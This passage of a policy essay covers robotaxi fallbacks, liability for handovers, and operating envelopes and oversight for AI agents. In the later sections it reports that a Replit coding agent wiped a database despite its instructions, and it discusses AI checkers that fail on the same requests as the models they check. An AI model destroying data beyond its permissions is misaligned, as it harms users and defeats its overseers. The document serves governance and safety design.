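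Remote support was slow here too. One passenger told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. After about half an hour, a recorded message gave a network problem as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, so this car could still move.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. If so, the case differs from San Francisco's, where the link worked but the people answering couldn't keep up. Zhu also argued that a car that loses its link should ideally still be able to reach the roadside by itself. By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing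 robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

In April, the authorities suspended new robotaxi licences across China and ordered an industry safety review, which ended in late June. Baidu's service returned to three districts of Wuhan by 3 August, about four months after the failure, according to the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技 (*消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). The cause remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same failure could stop another company's fleet.

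### How cautious should the trigger be?

A car that falls back at the slightest uncertainty will avoid some crashes, but it will also make many unnecessary stops. As with taking a fleet off a road, the car should stop when the chance of a crash multiplied by the harm it would cause exceeds the harm of stopping.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a crash costs $200,000. An isolated stop costs $20, made up of $10 for delay and $10 for a 1-in-20,000 chance that it causes another vehicle to crash. It is then best to stop when the chance of a crash from continuing exceeds 20/200,000, or 1 in 10,000.

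Stops do more harm when they happen together. If 1,000 cars each spend 1% of their time stopped in fallback, and they stop independently, about ten will be stopped at any moment, and rarely more than 20. If a shared cause stops them all at once, all 1,000 may be stopped for 1% of the time and none for the rest. The average is ten in both cases, but only the simultaneous stops can close a city's main roads.

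To include this effect, suppose each stopped car adds $1 to the cost of every other stop in its group, because the cars block one another and the routes around them. In a group of 100, the average stop then costs $20 + $99 = $119. The table shows the invented results per million miles.

| Chance of a crash at which the car stops | Stops | Crashes from driving on | Total cost, isolated stops | Total cost, groups of 100 |
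|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4.0 | $802,000 | $812,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 | $620,000 | $719,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.0 | $500,000 | $995,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 1.8 | $760,000 | $2,740,000 |

Of these four triggers, 1 in 10,000 is best when stops are isolated. When stops come in groups of 100, 1 in 2,000 is best, so the car should need stronger evidence of danger before it stops. If only some stops come in groups, the best trigger changes once about 30% of them do. A company that tested one car at a time would never see the results in the last column. Dai and colleagues point out more generally that rare, correlated failures can account for most of the harm to society.

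A group of stops may do even more harm because the event that stops the cars often creates other emergencies, which make a blocked street more harmful. On 20 December, San Francisco's 911 operators received 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%.

Making group stops less harmful would be better than raising the trigger, though, since raising it accepts one more crash per million miles in this example. If cars could park out of the traffic lanes, so that each added only 20 cents to the cost of the others, the average stop in a group of 100 would cost about $40. The 1-in-10,000 trigger would again be cheapest, at $599,000. A company could also use a different trigger in a marked blackout area, as long as it had tested the cars there.

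A company that considers only its own costs may choose a different trigger. In the example, a company that paid for every crash but paid less than about $2.70 of the cost of each stop would choose the lowest trigger and make 20,000 stops per million miles. People on delayed buses and in delayed ambulances would bear most of the cost of those stops.

The response should also depend on the kind of uncertainty. After a collision, moving the car can cause irreversible injury, and collisions are rare enough that waiting for a person would seldom overload the remote staff. When a traffic light loses power, waiting gives less protection, and hundreds of cars may need help at once. Cruise should therefore have made its car wait after the collision, while Waymo had good reason to let its cars handle more of these outages without remote help.

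### What California asks applicants to explain

California DMV's deployment rules require a company applying for a driverless permit to describe several parts of its fallback:

- how the car identifies bad weather that requires it to reach a minimal risk condition
- how it reacts outside its operational design domain (ODD), for example by stopping automatically or continuing until it reaches a safe place
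- what backup it has if the communication link fails or weakens
- how it comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure of the driving system, including moving a safe distance from active traffic lanes where practicable
- how the company deals with a car that has reached a minimal risk condition, including the roles and responsibilities of its staff

The description of staff roles has to cover stops the car makes on its own, stops a remote worker orders, and stops after a communication, hardware or software failure. It should specify who talks to the passengers, who decides whether the car may move, and who collects it if it can't. It shouldn't rely on firefighters. SFCTA reports that Waymo and city officials agreed at the hearing that companies relied too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

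The preference for leaving traffic lanes is sensible and would have helped the passengers in Wuhan. But the Cruise car was also trying to leave its lane. An application should therefore explain how the car checks that nobody is under or against it before it moves, and what it does if the sensors needed for that check are damaged.

These requirements cover one car much better than a fleet. They don't limit how long a car may stand in a lane, or require companies to say how many cars their staff could help at once. Companies now file immobilisation reports that record simultaneous stops, but only after they have happened.

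The DMV could ask each applicant to load-test its full fleet in a simulated blackout, with a realistic number of remote staff, and report how many cars stopped, where and for how long. The applicant would repeat the test with the mobile network down and with its depots closed. City dispatchers could call the company's emergency line during a drill to check whether someone answers within the 30 seconds that California now requires. Waymo would have to run the test again as its fleet grew, because a staff that can support 800 cars in a blackout may not be able to support 2,000.

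## Who answers for what happens after a fallback?

Some fallbacks hand control to a person. Suppose an empty driverless taxi is travelling at about 29 mph towards a cyclist who has stopped in the lane to turn. The software detects an object but can't tell whether it is a cyclist or a plastic sheet that the car could drive over. Four seconds before impact, the car hands control to a remote supervisor who is watching ten cars. The supervisor brakes three seconds later, and the car hits the cyclist at about 23 mph. The provider chose the four-second warning, but the supervisor works for the deployer, a separate company.

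The supervisor had to brake well before the four seconds were up. With the same brakes as in the earlier dry-road example, the car needs 23.4 metres to stop from this speed. It was 52 metres away at the handover, so the supervisor had (52 − 23.4)/13 = 2.2 seconds to start braking. If the software had braked when it asked for help, the car would have stopped with almost 29 metres to spare.

People who ask who is responsible for the injury may be asking any of four questions:

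| Question | Answer in the imagined case |
|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | The provider, whose software didn't brake, and the supervisor, who braked too late |
| Who had the power to prevent it? | Mainly the provider, and the deployer through its staffing; the supervisor for 2.2 seconds |
| Who must pay? | Whoever the law names, often an insurer |
| Who must explain? | The provider and the deployer, which hold the records |

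The supervisor was a cause of the injury, because braking 0.8 seconds sooner would have prevented it. But the supervisor had very little power over the outcome. An insurer may have to pay even though it did nothing to cause the injury. Only the provider can explain why the warning lasted four seconds.

### Can it be nobody's fault?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is rightly responsible. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. An ordinary machine's manual specifies how the machine will behave. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently. A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets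 this arrangement because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will improve, but it couldn't have foreseen this wait. Matthias adds that people often can't supervise such a machine, because it has more information than a person does or acts too fast, and that society won't give these machines up because simpler ones can't do the work.

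Somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine and can answer for that choice. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, report the usual response, that refusing to use such machines would sacrifice their benefits as they become safer on average. That may justify the choice, but somebody still made it. A company that expects one serious injury per ten million miles can't name the victim in advance, but it can decide whether that rate is acceptable and set money aside. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't rule out individual errors. Surgeons can't rule them out either, and they still answer for the decision to operate.

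The gap is also smaller for a fallback than for the learned parts of a system. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would fail to recognise this cyclist, but an engineer chose the four-second warning and could have calculated beforehand that it left the supervisor only 2.2 seconds.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If responsibility traces back to a human, others can hold that human responsible, so there is no gap. If it traces back to nobody, and a machine can't deserve blame, then the demand for someone to blame is mistaken, so there is still no gap.

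Tigard also treats responsibility as a flexible practice. Vallor and Vierkant cite Tigard's point that people already answer for dogs that bite unpredictably. We can also demand that a system do better in future without settling who deserves blame. Tigard wrote in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) that there are often good reasons to hold humans responsible, and doesn't mean to excuse companies.

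The second half of the dilemma is its weak point. An injured cyclist who learns that nobody deserves blame still has hospital bills and no account of what happened. Vallor and Vierkant think Tigard also needs to explain what justifies holding people responsible. In their view, the practice is justified when it makes people act more responsibly later. This works only if the people involved are vulnerable to each other's reactions, and staff deep inside a large organisation may never face anyone their system has hurt. Vallor and Vierkant consider this "vulnerability gap" more serious than a lack of knowledge or control, which people also lack for much of their own behaviour.

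Much of this dispute is about blame, but a society can settle the other questions without deciding who is to blame. In many places, for example, a dog's owner pays for a bite whether or not the owner was careless. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses a classification by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that separates gaps in blame from gaps in explanation and from cases where nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. The last kind of gap matters most for the cyclist, because closing it would have prevented the injury.

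### Blaming the nearest human

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", however, the operator protects the technology at their own expense. Elish starts from the premises that designers, managers, regulators and operators share control of a complex system, and that news reports, certification rules and the law tend to focus on whoever was at the controls.

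Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, is one of Elish's main cases. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them wrongly raised the nose. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

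Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Under the certification rules, too, the blame for a failed handover falls only on the pilot, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over.

In 2018 an Uber test car, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while that software drove. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

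Defenders of the ordinary view can answer that the nearest human sometimes deserves much of the blame. The Uber driver's job was to watch the road, and a video showed her looking down. Elish accepts that operators' mistakes contribute to accidents. Excusing operators completely would also remove one reason for them to stay alert. And a few famous disasters are too small a sample to show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

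Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had worked for months before the press reported it. An operator is therefore more likely to be blamed unfairly if a warning did appear on the screen, even one that came too late to be useful.

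The imagined supervisor is in that position. The log would show a request for help and then three seconds with no response, and the provider could truthfully say that a human was in control at the moment of impact. The remote assistant in Michigan who misjudged the Austin school bus could have become a crumple zone in the same way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a chatbot recommends a harmful drug and the nurse who was supposed to check its advice gets the blame.

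### What meaningful control requires

A human in the loop may therefore have very little control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, under which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper argues that a machine can be part of how a person decides and acts, and turns the theory into two design requirements.

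The first is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour must respond to changes in the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. For example, an image program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies failed at this because it was actually detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second requirement is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

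The imagined taxi fails both tests. It should have braked for the cyclist but didn't. The provider's engineers knew the software's limits but expected the supervisor to catch its mistakes. The supervisor expected to take the blame but didn't know how late a request could arrive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of an autonomous weapon and the commanders who use it.

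A person doesn't have to approve every action to meet either requirement. A car that brakes for any object it can't classify and then asks for help is under better human control than one that asks before braking.

Tracking doesn't settle whose reasons the system should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede this, and accept that a system under meaningful human control can still serve a bad purpose. A company could also formally satisfy tracing by naming a responsible person who can't change the software. That person should at least have the power to stop the service.

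### How fast do people take over?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about drivers taking control back from automated cars. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis it cites, of 520 takeover cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, which is longer than the imagined supervisor had.

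An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times usually have a long tail, with some drivers needing much more time than the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a median of 2.2. Half of all drivers would miss the 2.2-second limit, about 6% would need more than six seconds, and 1% would need more than ten.

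The quality of a takeover matters as well as its speed. Drivers who get very little warning tend to overreact, and Liang and colleagues found that results improve as the warning gets longer, up to a point. If the request comes much too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The review therefore favours adapting the warning time to the situation by adding a margin to the predicted takeover time. Drivers also differ in ability, and *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the most important personal factor in whether they avoided a collision.

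United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts a manoeuvre to stop. Some cars with less advanced systems give the driver much less time. In the road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

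These results come from drivers in a car or a simulator, and response times can differ considerably between the two. A remote operator may be more alert than a driver who has been watching a film, but sees the road through a delayed video link and may be busy with another car. Specialists interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a safer sequence, in which the car alerts the remote operator while already moving to a safe state, and the operator takes over once it gets there, usually at a standstill. How quickly the operator responds then affects how long the car blocks the road, but not whether it hits a cyclist.

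### Three legal answers

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, doesn't commit an offence because of how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If the car needs them to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and gives them a set period to respond. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period, and it must deal safely with a failure to respond. The user-in-charge's immunity ends when the period ends, even if they haven't taken control.

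This rule keeps criminal blame from shifting to a person when a car hands over control just before a crash. Its value depends on the length of the period, since four seconds would leave many people open to blame before they could respond. It also protects only someone inside the vehicle, so the imagined supervisor would not be immune. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators, which are companies with a general duty to detect and respond to problems.

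Under a separate British law from 2018, when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to wait for the provider and deployer to settle a dispute about the software.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

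The new directive also changes how the law treats software updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a new release had cut the taxi's warning from ten seconds to four, the provider couldn't defend itself by showing that the original version wasn't defective. The rule on missing updates can also cover software that has become unsafe through drift.

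One of the remaining defences still reflects Matthias's argument. A manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states may limit this defence. It would be hard to use for the four-second warning, because researchers have been measuring takeover times for years.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver, as Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a violation has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The state law that created the notices doesn't attach a fine to them. Koopman told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that what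 matters is what happens as a result of the notice.

The notice requires the manufacturer to explain the violation, even if a remote worker contributed to it. Covington notes that California separately requires manufacturers to show they can pay court judgments, through insurance, their own funds or a surety bond. Neither requirement determines how much the remote worker was at fault.

### When caution does the harm

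Stopping can also hurt people, and it is often harder to find anyone who answers for that harm. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the San Francisco power cut. If a patient dies after such a delay, the family has to show what would have happened without the delay.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay cuts a patient's chance of survival from 60% to 40%. Among 100 such patients, 60 would die instead of 40, so the delay caused 20 of the 60 deaths, and the chance that it caused any particular one is one in three. A court that asks whether the delay more likely than not caused the death would therefore reject all 60 claims, including those for the 20 deaths the delay did cause.

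A refused service is even less likely to produce a claim. A taxi that won't enter a flooded district may leave a wheelchair user without a way home, and a care home's robot that stops in a corridor may leave a resident without lunch. In both cases there has been no crash, and the system has followed its rules. The EU's product liability directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a missed appointment. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* describes this kind of harm in AI caregiving, where a system can work as designed while nobody notices or meets a particular person's need.

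It makes sense to assign responsibility for these harms by rule instead of waiting for someone to prove fault. The deployer is usually the best choice, because it decides how many cars to send out, how many staff support them and what happens to a stranded customer. A city could charge the deployer for each minute a car blocks a traffic lane. A care home could name a staff member to bring meals when the robot stops. If the provider's software caused the stop, the deployer could recover the cost from the provider under their contract.

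### The wrong penalty makes fallbacks worse

A regulator that punished every fallback would give companies a reason to make their cars drive on in doubtful situations. One that ignored fallbacks would let companies stop cars whenever it suited them and leave other people with the delays. The earlier example, in which a crash costs $200,000 and an isolated stop costs $20, shows how much the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the company pays for the whole crash but only $5 of the cost of a stop. With a penalty of F dollars per stop, it will stop the car when

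p × 200,000 > 5 + F,

where p is the chance of a crash if the car continues.

| Penalty per stop | The car stops when the chance of a crash exceeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 40,000 | Too many stops |
| $15 | 1 in 10,000 | The best balance |
| $500 | 1 in 400 | Too many crashes |

The best penalty equals the part of the harm from stopping that the company doesn't already pay, here $15. A $500 ticket would make the company accept 25 times as much risk before stopping. The best penalty is lower if the company doesn't pay the full cost of crashes. If it paid for only half of each crash, a $15 penalty would make it keep driving until the risk reached 1 in 5,000, and the best penalty would be $5.

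Charging for each minute a car blocks a traffic lane works better than a flat fine because the charge increases with the harm. But it shouldn't create pressure to move a car right after a collision, since Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over too soon. The charge could start only after someone has confirmed that the car can move safely.

Handovers to people create another bad incentive. Suppose a company pays the full cost of a crash if its software is in control, but only a tenth if a human supervisor has taken over. It then saves money by handing over whenever the supervisor is less than ten times as likely to crash as the software. The law can remove this incentive by keeping the company liable until the supervisor has had a reasonable chance to understand the situation and act. The supervisor would still answer for sleeping on duty or ignoring a clear warning.

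### What an investigator needs to see

A crash report that records only who was in control at impact would point to the supervisor. US federal crash reporting avoids part of this problem, because it covers crashes in which the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. To divide responsibility fairly, an investigator also needs records from both companies, with all the times taken from synchronised clocks:

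| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and the software's classifications | When the car could first have braked |
| Times when the request left the car and reached the supervisor | How much warning the supervisor actually had |
| A copy of what the supervisor saw and heard | Whether the danger was visible |
| The supervisor's commands and the car's responses | Whether the link or the brakes added a delay |
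| Other cars and requests assigned to the supervisor | Whether the deployer had overloaded the desk |
| Software version, recent changes and takeover tests | Why the provider thought four seconds was enough |
| Earlier late handovers and what the companies did about them | Who knew of the danger and could have removed it |

UN Regulation 157 already requires cars with automated lane keeping to record the times of events such as takeover requests, driver overrides and emergency manoeuvres. These records would show the order of events in the car, but not what a remote supervisor saw or how many other cars needed help.

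The companies hold most of these records and may not want to hand them over. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a company has little to gain from withholding a damaging log.

A fair inquiry would also show other trained supervisors the same four seconds, with the same video delay and the same number of cars. If nine out of ten brake in time, the investigator should ask why this supervisor didn't, but if most also hit the cyclist, the investigator should question whoever approved the four-second warning.

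## How do these arrangements carry over to general-purpose AI agents?

A general-purpose AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as email, databases and payment systems. The same model can answer a shop's customers, write software or help to defend a network. A car company can describe the roads its product will drive on and test how it drives. A model's maker can't describe and test every task, so the company that deploys an agent usually has to write much of the operating envelope itself.

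### An envelope for a software agent

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to answer its customers. The envelope might look like this:

| Part | The agent may do alone | A person must approve | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up orders | Redirect a delivery | Edit prices |
| Data | The customer's own orders | Notes from earlier disputes | Card numbers |
| Money | Refunds up to $100 each and $2,000 a day | Larger refunds | Payments to new accounts |
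| Actions that are hard to undo | Send routine replies | Close an account | Delete records |

The daily total is there because an agent could otherwise pay out $5,000 in one afternoon as 50 refunds of $100.

The last column is safest if the agent has no access to those tools, since an instruction works only if the agent follows it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit wiped a database. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a backup saved the data after the agent's instructions had failed to protect it. Replit then separated test data from live data, improved its ability to undo changes, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

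A simple calculation helps to decide which refunds a person should approve. Let p be the chance that a refund is wrong, q the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, H the money the shop would lose for good, and r the cost of a review. A review is worthwhile when

q × p × H > r, or H > r / (q × p).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a review costs $2, one refund in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch 80% of mistakes. The shop should then review refunds above $250, so its $100 limit is cautious. If reviewers get so many requests that they catch only 20% of mistakes, the threshold rises to $1,000. Holding each refund for a day, so that the shop can cancel it, reduces H and the need for reviews. But if a new model gets one refund in 20 wrong and reviewers still catch 80% of mistakes, the threshold falls to $50 and the $100 limit is too loose.

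### What is harder than for a car

A car company can define its cars' operating conditions by listing road types, speeds, weather and areas. The conditions for a shop's AI agent include anything a customer might write, in any language, and every file or web page the agent opens. Some people will also try to mislead it. The shop can't exclude dishonest messages the way the DMV can exclude snow from a car's permit, because the agent may not recognise them.

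An agent's envelope therefore has to rely more on limiting actions, and on the few conditions that software can look up. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, apply this idea to agents that defend computer networks. They define the envelope as a set of permitted combinations:

envelope ⊆ assets × time windows × data sensitivity × responses.

The first three parts are conditions and the fourth is the action, so this version of the ODD includes actions, which California's legal definition leaves out. For example, an agent might be allowed to disconnect a test machine from the network during normal operation, but not a customer-facing server during maintenance.

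An extra rule can widen the agent's operating limits in an emergency. For example, it could temporarily allow the agent to isolate a live server if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check found the system trustworthy. This makes sense when an attack spreads in minutes, but an attacker who could fake those signs might get the agent to shut down the service.

Users also find new tasks for an agent. Suppose the shop tested its agent on questions about deliveries, and customers begin to ask whether a wobbly bunk bed is safe for a child. The agent needs no new tool to answer, so it doesn't break any limit in the table. To notice the change, the shop would have to read some of the conversations. If a subject comes up in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 200 a week has a 98% chance of including at least one about it.

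An agent that remembers earlier work can change without a software update, so its version number doesn't fully identify the system that was tested. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes stored login details that still give access after the user meant them to lapse, and routines learned from one success that the agent repeats where they don't fit. The paper classifies 435 works on such agents and finds that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or removing it. Change control should cover the agent's memory and permissions as well as its software, and permissions should expire unless someone renews them.

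### When the vendor changes the model

A robotaxi company decides when to install its own new software, but the furniture shop may rent its model from a vendor that updates or retires it. The agent's behaviour can then change even though the shop's instructions, tools and limits stay the same. Lugo and Davis warned of the same problem in defence purchasing.

Ghanem would always have a person decide whether to replace a model. That person has a real choice only if the vendor keeps the old version available for a while and gives notice before retiring it. The shop should ask for both in its contract.

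The shop can also test for changes the vendor hasn't announced, for example by running 300 old requests with known answers every night. If the model gets them all right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for similar requests is 1%. This costs much less than driving 25,000 test miles, but if the requests are all about deliveries, the test provides no evidence about how the model handles requests about bunk beds.

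### Who writes the limits and who may change them?

Kang and colleagues divide the work among several companies. The deployer writes the operating envelope, keeps a record of each version, approves high-impact actions and practices taking control. The AI vendor validates the envelope, discloses known limits, warns of drift and supplies safety updates. An outside monitoring firm, if there is one, preserves records and can hold actions that are awaiting approval.

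This division makes sense because the deployer knows when it will move its files to a new server, and the vendor knows where its model tends to fail. But a vendor may earn more if its customers let the agent do more, which gives it a reason to approve a wide envelope. For the most powerful agents, Kang and colleagues also require independent validation.

Ghanem separates three jobs that people often combine under "human oversight":

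- The **operator** approves or carries out individual actions.
- The **supervisor** watches the agent at work, can stop it, and adjusts the envelope within a set policy.
- The **accountable owner** sets the policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the result.

In the furniture shop, these roles might be held by a refunds clerk, the customer service manager and a director. The owner must be independent of the team that builds or operates the models. The separation also makes it harder to turn the clerk into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the clerk has only ten seconds for each refund, the director has to explain why. Ghanem says an operator without enough time, information or skill "is not oversight".

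### How much autonomy for each action?

*ClinGuard*, by Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), proposes a check on hospital agents that do administrative work, such as finding a nursing home place for a patient who is ready to leave. A separate layer of software compares each action an agent proposes with fixed rules. The layer can approve the action, send it back for revision, block it or pass it to a person.

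The three proposals grant autonomy in different ways:

| Proposal | What receives permission | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| SecODD | A type of defensive action | Advice only; reversible action; high-impact action |
| *Builder, Defender, Breaker* | A type of action in building, defending or testing software | Five, from manual work to full autonomy |
| ClinGuard | One task, in one version of a care procedure, in one hospital unit | Drafting without acting; acting after approval; limited autonomy for low-risk administration |

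Ghanem sets an agent's level of autonomy according to how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone could undo it, how much time there is to act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the agent. Reversibility matters most. An agent may block a suspicious internet address without approval if the block expires automatically, but a person must approve changes to the code that controls who can log in.

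ClinGuard's permissions are the narrowest. An agent that has earned some autonomy on one ward has to earn it again on the next, as Eide and Holt's care robot does at each new site. If near misses or delays increase, the software lowers the agent's autonomy automatically. New rules need tests and a period of shadow running before the agent can have more autonomy. Autonomy should be easier to reduce than to increase, as it is for cars.

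ClinGuard uses a CUSUM test to detect drift and sets a new baseline whenever the model changes. If the new model is worse, the test will treat its worse results as normal. The hospital would need to compare the two baselines before it accepts the new one.

### Can one model check another?

A company could give the approval job to a second AI model, which would be faster and cheaper than a person. It works well only if the two models make different mistakes. Let b be the chance that the first model makes a harmful error on a given request, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Across all requests, the share of errors that get through is

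(average of b) × (average of t) + Cov(b, t).

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when both models tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of failing on nine requests in ten and a 50% chance on the rest. Each model's average failure rate is 9.5%, so a company that assumed the failures were independent would expect errors to get through on 0.9% of requests. The true figure is 2.7%, about three times as high.

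Ghanem proposes remeasuring this ratio whenever either model changes. Buying the checker from a different vendor may not help much, because vendors train their models on overlapping data. A person can also lose independence by reading the model's answer before forming a view. Fixed rules, like ClinGuard's, don't share a language model's blind spots, but they cover only the mistakes somebody thought to write a rule for.

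### What the proposals have tested

Ghanem reports no new experiment and states the main claims as hypotheses for others to test. One is that when an agent takes a great many actions, checking a sample of its work catches more errors than asking people to approve every action.

Kang and colleagues worked through two scenarios on paper. In the first, an agent mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware and isolates an important server. The logs, human oversight and recovery plan all pass, but the action falls outside the envelope because the envelope has no entry for the transfer. In the second, maintenance throws off a clock and login codes stop working. An agent suspects an attack and locks out everyone in the organisation, and people hear about it only afterwards. Kang and colleagues would remove the agent's authority to order mass lockouts and require two people to approve one.

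They also propose a score for how far the deployer has to answer for an action:

L = α × (1 if outside the envelope) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if a required safeguard failed).

P is the chance that a qualified person could have intervened in time, and policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. If all three weights are 1 and P is 95%, the first scenario scores 1.05. The deployer can estimate P from drills, but even 20 successes in 20 drills would show with 95% confidence only that P is above 86%.

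The scenarios show that the scheme can sort out a failure after it happens. They also show how hard it is to classify actions. The definitions list freezing a critical program's account as an example of a high-impact action, but the first scenario puts an agent that does this in the tier for reversible actions.

ClinGuard has the most test data. Wu and colleagues introduced five kinds of fault, such as a made-up policy or an action based on old data, into each of the proposals for 200 invented patients and 100 patients from a database of hospital records. The checks caught 91.1% of the faults for the invented patients and 87.4% for those from the database, and added about a tenth of a second to transactions that took around 25 seconds.

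The checks were designed to catch these faults. None of the proposals reached approval, partly because forms and insurance records were missing, so the test doesn't show how well ClinGuard lets good actions through. Wu and colleagues used one language model throughout, so they did not test what happens when a vendor replaces it. They have not yet used the system in live care but plan a trial at Duke Health.

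### Official guidance

Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first of its kind. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) reports that it advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data and to decide which actions a person must approve. This advice closely resembles the furniture shop's table.

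Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The May update added advice on third-party agents, groups of agents that work together, and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework reached version 1.5 four months after its launch, so the guidance can change almost as quickly as the models.

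The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It covers AI in general and divides a company's work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Kang and colleagues think frameworks like this one leave open whether an agent may take a particular action at a particular moment. For example, a company could follow the framework and still not know whether its agent may isolate a server on a Saturday night.

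### How OpenAI restricts its own models

Developers can restrict a model before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how a model moves from closed research environments to use by OpenAI's employees and then to the public, with a safety review required before each move. A company advisory group may review decisions to move a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

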